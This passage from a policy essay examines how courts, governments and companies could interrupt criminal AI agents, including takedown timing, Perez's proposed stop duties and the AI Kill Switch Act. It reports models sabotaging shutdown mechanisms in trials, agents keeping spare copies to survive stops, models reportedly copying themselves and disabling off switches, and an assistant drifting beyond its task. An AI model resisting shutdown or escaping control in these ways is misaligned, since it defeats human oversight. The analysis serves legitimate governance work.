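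The findings Martin describes do not include agents copying themselves across hijacked machines. However, *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026), which Microsoft published on 1 December, describes attackers who used AI to speed up break-ins to Linux servers. Such servers would suit copies of an agent better than home computers would, but using AI to break into a server is different from leaving an agent there to run on its own.

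The British agency named six frameworks, of which Artex was getting the most attention. It expects tools to "come and go", so taking down one framework's website would probably achieve little. The current frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, though later ones may not be. The agency also said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. For many of the invoice agent's victims, such practice would be cheaper than any takedown.

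### An illustration of repeated stops

Most operators rebuild after a takedown, so it matters how quickly the authorities can stop the agent again. Suppose the operator takes R days to rebuild, and the next order takes effect T days after the agent returns. In each cycle, the agent is stopped for R days and runs for T days, so the share of time it is stopped is R/(R+T).

The numbers below are invented to show how the formula works.

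| Rebuilding time (R) | Time to the next stop (T) | Share of time stopped | Stops per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 14 days | 12.5% | 23 |
| 2 days | 4 days | 33% | 61 |
| 2 days | 1 day | 67% | 122 |
| 6 hours | 1 day | 20% | 292 |
| 6 hours | 3 hours | 67% | 973 |

T includes the time needed to notice that the agent is back, connect the new server with the old agent, get an order and have a company carry it out. Suppose T is 14 days, with three days to find the agent, ten to get the order and one to carry it out. A standing order, like those that Microsoft's court monitors apply, could remove almost all of the ten days. T would fall to about four days, and the agent would be stopped for a third of the time instead of an eighth. Reaching 67% would also require finding the agent and cutting it off within a day, which a court cannot bring about.

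An agent could shorten R by renting a new server, restoring a copy of itself and resuming work while its operator slept. If this took six hours instead of two days, and T were one day, the agent would be stopped only 20% of the time. The authorities would have to act within three hours to get back to 67%. If the agent already had a spare copy running elsewhere, R would be close to zero, and stopping it would do little unless the authorities stopped every copy at once.

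Some agents might prepare for this without being asked. Perez cites more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, models resisted shutdown only about 16% of the time. The higher figure is probably a poor guide to ordinary use, but a criminal can tell an agent to keep backups.

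The formula measures time but not harm. Some booters were back within a day of the December 2022 seizures, but the number of attacks took about six weeks to recover, partly because customers were slow to return. The invoice agent has no customers, but a two-day interruption could give victims time to change their passwords, and the agent would then have to break in again.

### What botnet orders never had to settle

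Waledac had no lawful use, so the judge did not have to protect its users. An order against an AI agent, however, may affect lawful users of the same account, server or model. If the invoice agent uses a stolen key, closing the whole account would also stop the paying customer's software, when replacing the key would be enough to stop the agent. A court should therefore specify the activity that has to stop, not just the equipment to turn off, and ask what else depends on the account or server.

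Stopping a machine from sending spam is also safe, but stopping an agent in the middle of a task may not be. Perez compares this with the 2013 disaster at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. Firefighters putting out a fire on a parked oil train shut down its locomotive, as railway instructions directed, but the locomotive had been supplying air to the brakes. The train later rolled downhill and derailed in the town, where fire and explosions killed 47 people.

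Stopping an agent while it is adjusting a water plant or moving a company's money could also leave a task unfinished in a dangerous way. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state", but Perez notes that the Act does not define a safe state. Even the invoice agent could leave fraudulent payments scheduled for the next morning, so whoever stops it should warn the banks at the same time.

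It is also harder to prove that an agent is harmful. Microsoft could show a judge that a botnet's malware had no honest purpose, whereas the frameworks in the British warning are security-testing tools. The invoice agent's requests to its model, such as summarising an inbox or drafting a reply about a payment, might be the same as an office assistant's. Anthropic expects that attackers' requests to a model will reveal less about how dangerous they are, and that the software they build around the model will become the better indicator. A provider sees little of that software when it runs on someone else's computer. The case against the invoice agent would therefore rest mainly on what happened to its victims.

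A lawful agent can also go wrong gradually. Perez describes an assistant that drifts beyond its task in steps, none of which would by itself justify stopping it. A court would need evidence of the whole sequence, and several companies may each hold only part of that evidence.

Finally, a judge who shuts down a botnet never has to decide when it may restart. Perez suggests aviation as a model for that decision. When the US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, it set no return date. It later specified the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. American officials handled the return of Fable 5 similarly, but through negotiation, with no law requiring it. The invoice agent should never restart, but if criminals hijacked a company's legitimate agent, the company would need to know what to fix and who could approve the agent's return.

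### Perez's duties and emergency power

Perez found seven AI governance instruments with binding requirements about stopping. Only three, from the EU, Korea and Vietnam, apply to an AI system while it is running. None of the seven covers the servers, processors or power supply that an agent depends on.

The EU's AI Act requires anyone using a high-risk system to suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. This duty may work for a bank with a faulty lending system, but it is useless when the user is running the system to steal. No public authority can operate the system's built-in stop. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain life-threatening incidents within 24 hours, and New York will do so from January 2027. Neither state gives the office that receives the report any power to stop the model.

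Perez would require every company that controls a point where an agent can be stopped to maintain a way to stop it there, and to use it when ordered. Before an agent went into service, the companies involved would agree on a binding plan for interrupting it. To prevent serious and imminent harm, a government agency would also have emergency authority to order computing companies, model hosts and operators of the gateways between agents and their tools to interrupt a specified activity.

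In each order, the agency would give its reasons, limit the disruption to other users and specify what had to happen before the activity could resume. The order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary, and the people affected could get a prompt review. Under American environmental law, the regulator can already issue a similar emergency order itself, for up to 60 days, if a lawsuit would be impracticable.

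This would help most against an agent that uses an American model provider or rented servers in a cooperating state. The agency would not need a victim willing to pay for a lawsuit, and could act before one had time to file. It could also compel unwilling companies to help. Perez recalls the coalition that formed against the Conficker worm, which began spreading in 2008. One participant said the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything" because its members would quit.

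But Perez does not address how far an order should reach across borders, which is the main difficulty with a foreign agent. A bulletproof host would not maintain a stop mechanism for the authorities, and owners of hijacked computers do not know they are hosting anything. A criminal would not agree on an interruption plan before starting a fraud. The power to issue such orders could be extended to networks that carry a bulletproof host's traffic, but it would then need strict limits to protect the host's neighbours.

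A faster procedure also attracts impostors. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A hosting company in a hurry could make a similar mistake with a forged government order. Perez therefore wants a way to check who issued a command and whether they were authorized to. The check would have to be independent of the agent.

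Perez's most useful idea against the invoice agent may be a law requiring a delay between the instruction for certain actions and their irreversible effect. The delay would not stop the agent, but a bank might, for example, hold a transfer for a day so that someone could cancel it. The victims' own banks would apply the delay, so it would work equally well in all four settings. It would also slow honest payments, and Perez would limit it to actions whose potential harm justifies the wait. The first payment to a supplier's new bank account seems a good candidate.

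### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, says the bill is about systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The bill would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and companies that sell access to such systems and earn at least $500 million a year from them. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

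The bill would require the companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access and shut the system down. They would also have to be able to suspend a particular account or pattern of use that they or the Secretary had identified as a risk, including a risk of breaking the law. Targeted suspension is the right tool against the invoice agent because it doesn't affect other users. But the leading providers can already close accounts, and the bill would not help them identify the account behind the fraud.

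The emergency power is a worse fit. The Secretary could order a company to act only after a "covered incident". This could be sabotage of a shutdown, a system hiding its activity from a monitor, a loss of control, or conduct "unintended by a developer or operator" that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The invoice agent's operator intends the fraud. A lawyer could argue that the model developer's lack of intent is enough, but the losses would still have to reach $100 million. The definition of a loss of control has no such threshold. It covers a system that pursues a goal its "developer or operator" did not intend, but it would take a very broad reading to include every crime the developer did not want.

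The bill handles what happens after a stop better than most botnet orders do. The company would have to preserve the model and its activity records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, and officials would then check that it had. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. A federal appeals court could also review the order.

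Unlike Perez's proposal, the bill sets no expiry date for orders and no conditions for restarting. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the problem of continuity for businesses that depend on a model. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the Secretary to consider backup systems and the danger to critical infrastructure when writing the rules.

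The US kill switch bill would do little about agents running outside the large American providers. A small Dutch host running a downloaded model would fall far below the revenue threshold, and a bulletproof host would ignore the law. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that models have already been caught trying to copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives and disable an off switch. If an agent did copy itself elsewhere, a switch at the original company would not shut down the copy.

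The bill had not become law by early October. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Mistakes, critics and sovereignty

Faster stops would also mean more mistakes. In the illustration, cutting T from 14 days to one raises the number of stops from 23 to 122 a year. If 1% of stops hit the wrong target, pursuing a single agent would lead to more than one mistake a year, up from about one every four years. At 973 stops a year, there would be almost ten.

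One percent may be optimistic. OpenAI's agents relayed traffic through a stranger's account during the Hugging Face intrusion, and an order based on the first visible address would have affected that person. Operators could also plant false clues to get a competitor disconnected. The first action against an agent should therefore be easy to reverse. A host can suspend a server and keep its contents, and the owner should be able to reach someone who can restore it the same day. No-IP had no such chance before Microsoft's order disrupted millions of its customers' addresses.

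Governments could also use stop requests against critics abroad. A government could accuse an exile group's translation agent of spreading extremism or committing fraud. Perez describes China's AI rules as built for information control. The rules require providers to stop generating illegal content, and they direct the internet regulator to arrange technical measures against services from outside the mainland. A court in Amsterdam should not enforce a Chinese ban on political speech just because the speaker used an AI agent.

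Democracies can raise the same concern. American sanctions closed Autistici/Inventati, although neither Italy nor the Netherlands suspected it of a crime. The best protection is for the host's country to decide each request under its own law and refuse political cases. States could reserve fast procedures for a short list of offences that they all punish, such as fraud and breaking into computers. These procedures would cover the invoice agent but not an agent that publishes articles. A government could still invent a fraud allegation, so the server should come back on unless the requesting state supplies its evidence within a few days.

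The loss of sovereignty remains a problem. A state that promises to stop servers within hours at another state's request gives up most of the time it would have to decide whether it should. States whose businesses depend on American models have even less say, as Europeans found when Fable 5 disappeared. And when foreign police change software on hijacked computers, the country where the computers are may not know.

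The EU's rule on terrorist content is a reasonable compromise for rented servers, because the host obeys a removal order first and its own country reviews the order afterwards. A similar rule for AI agents would keep the delay T short and give the host's country the final decision. But it requires states to trust one another's evidence, and few of the governments that shelter these operators would be suitable partners.
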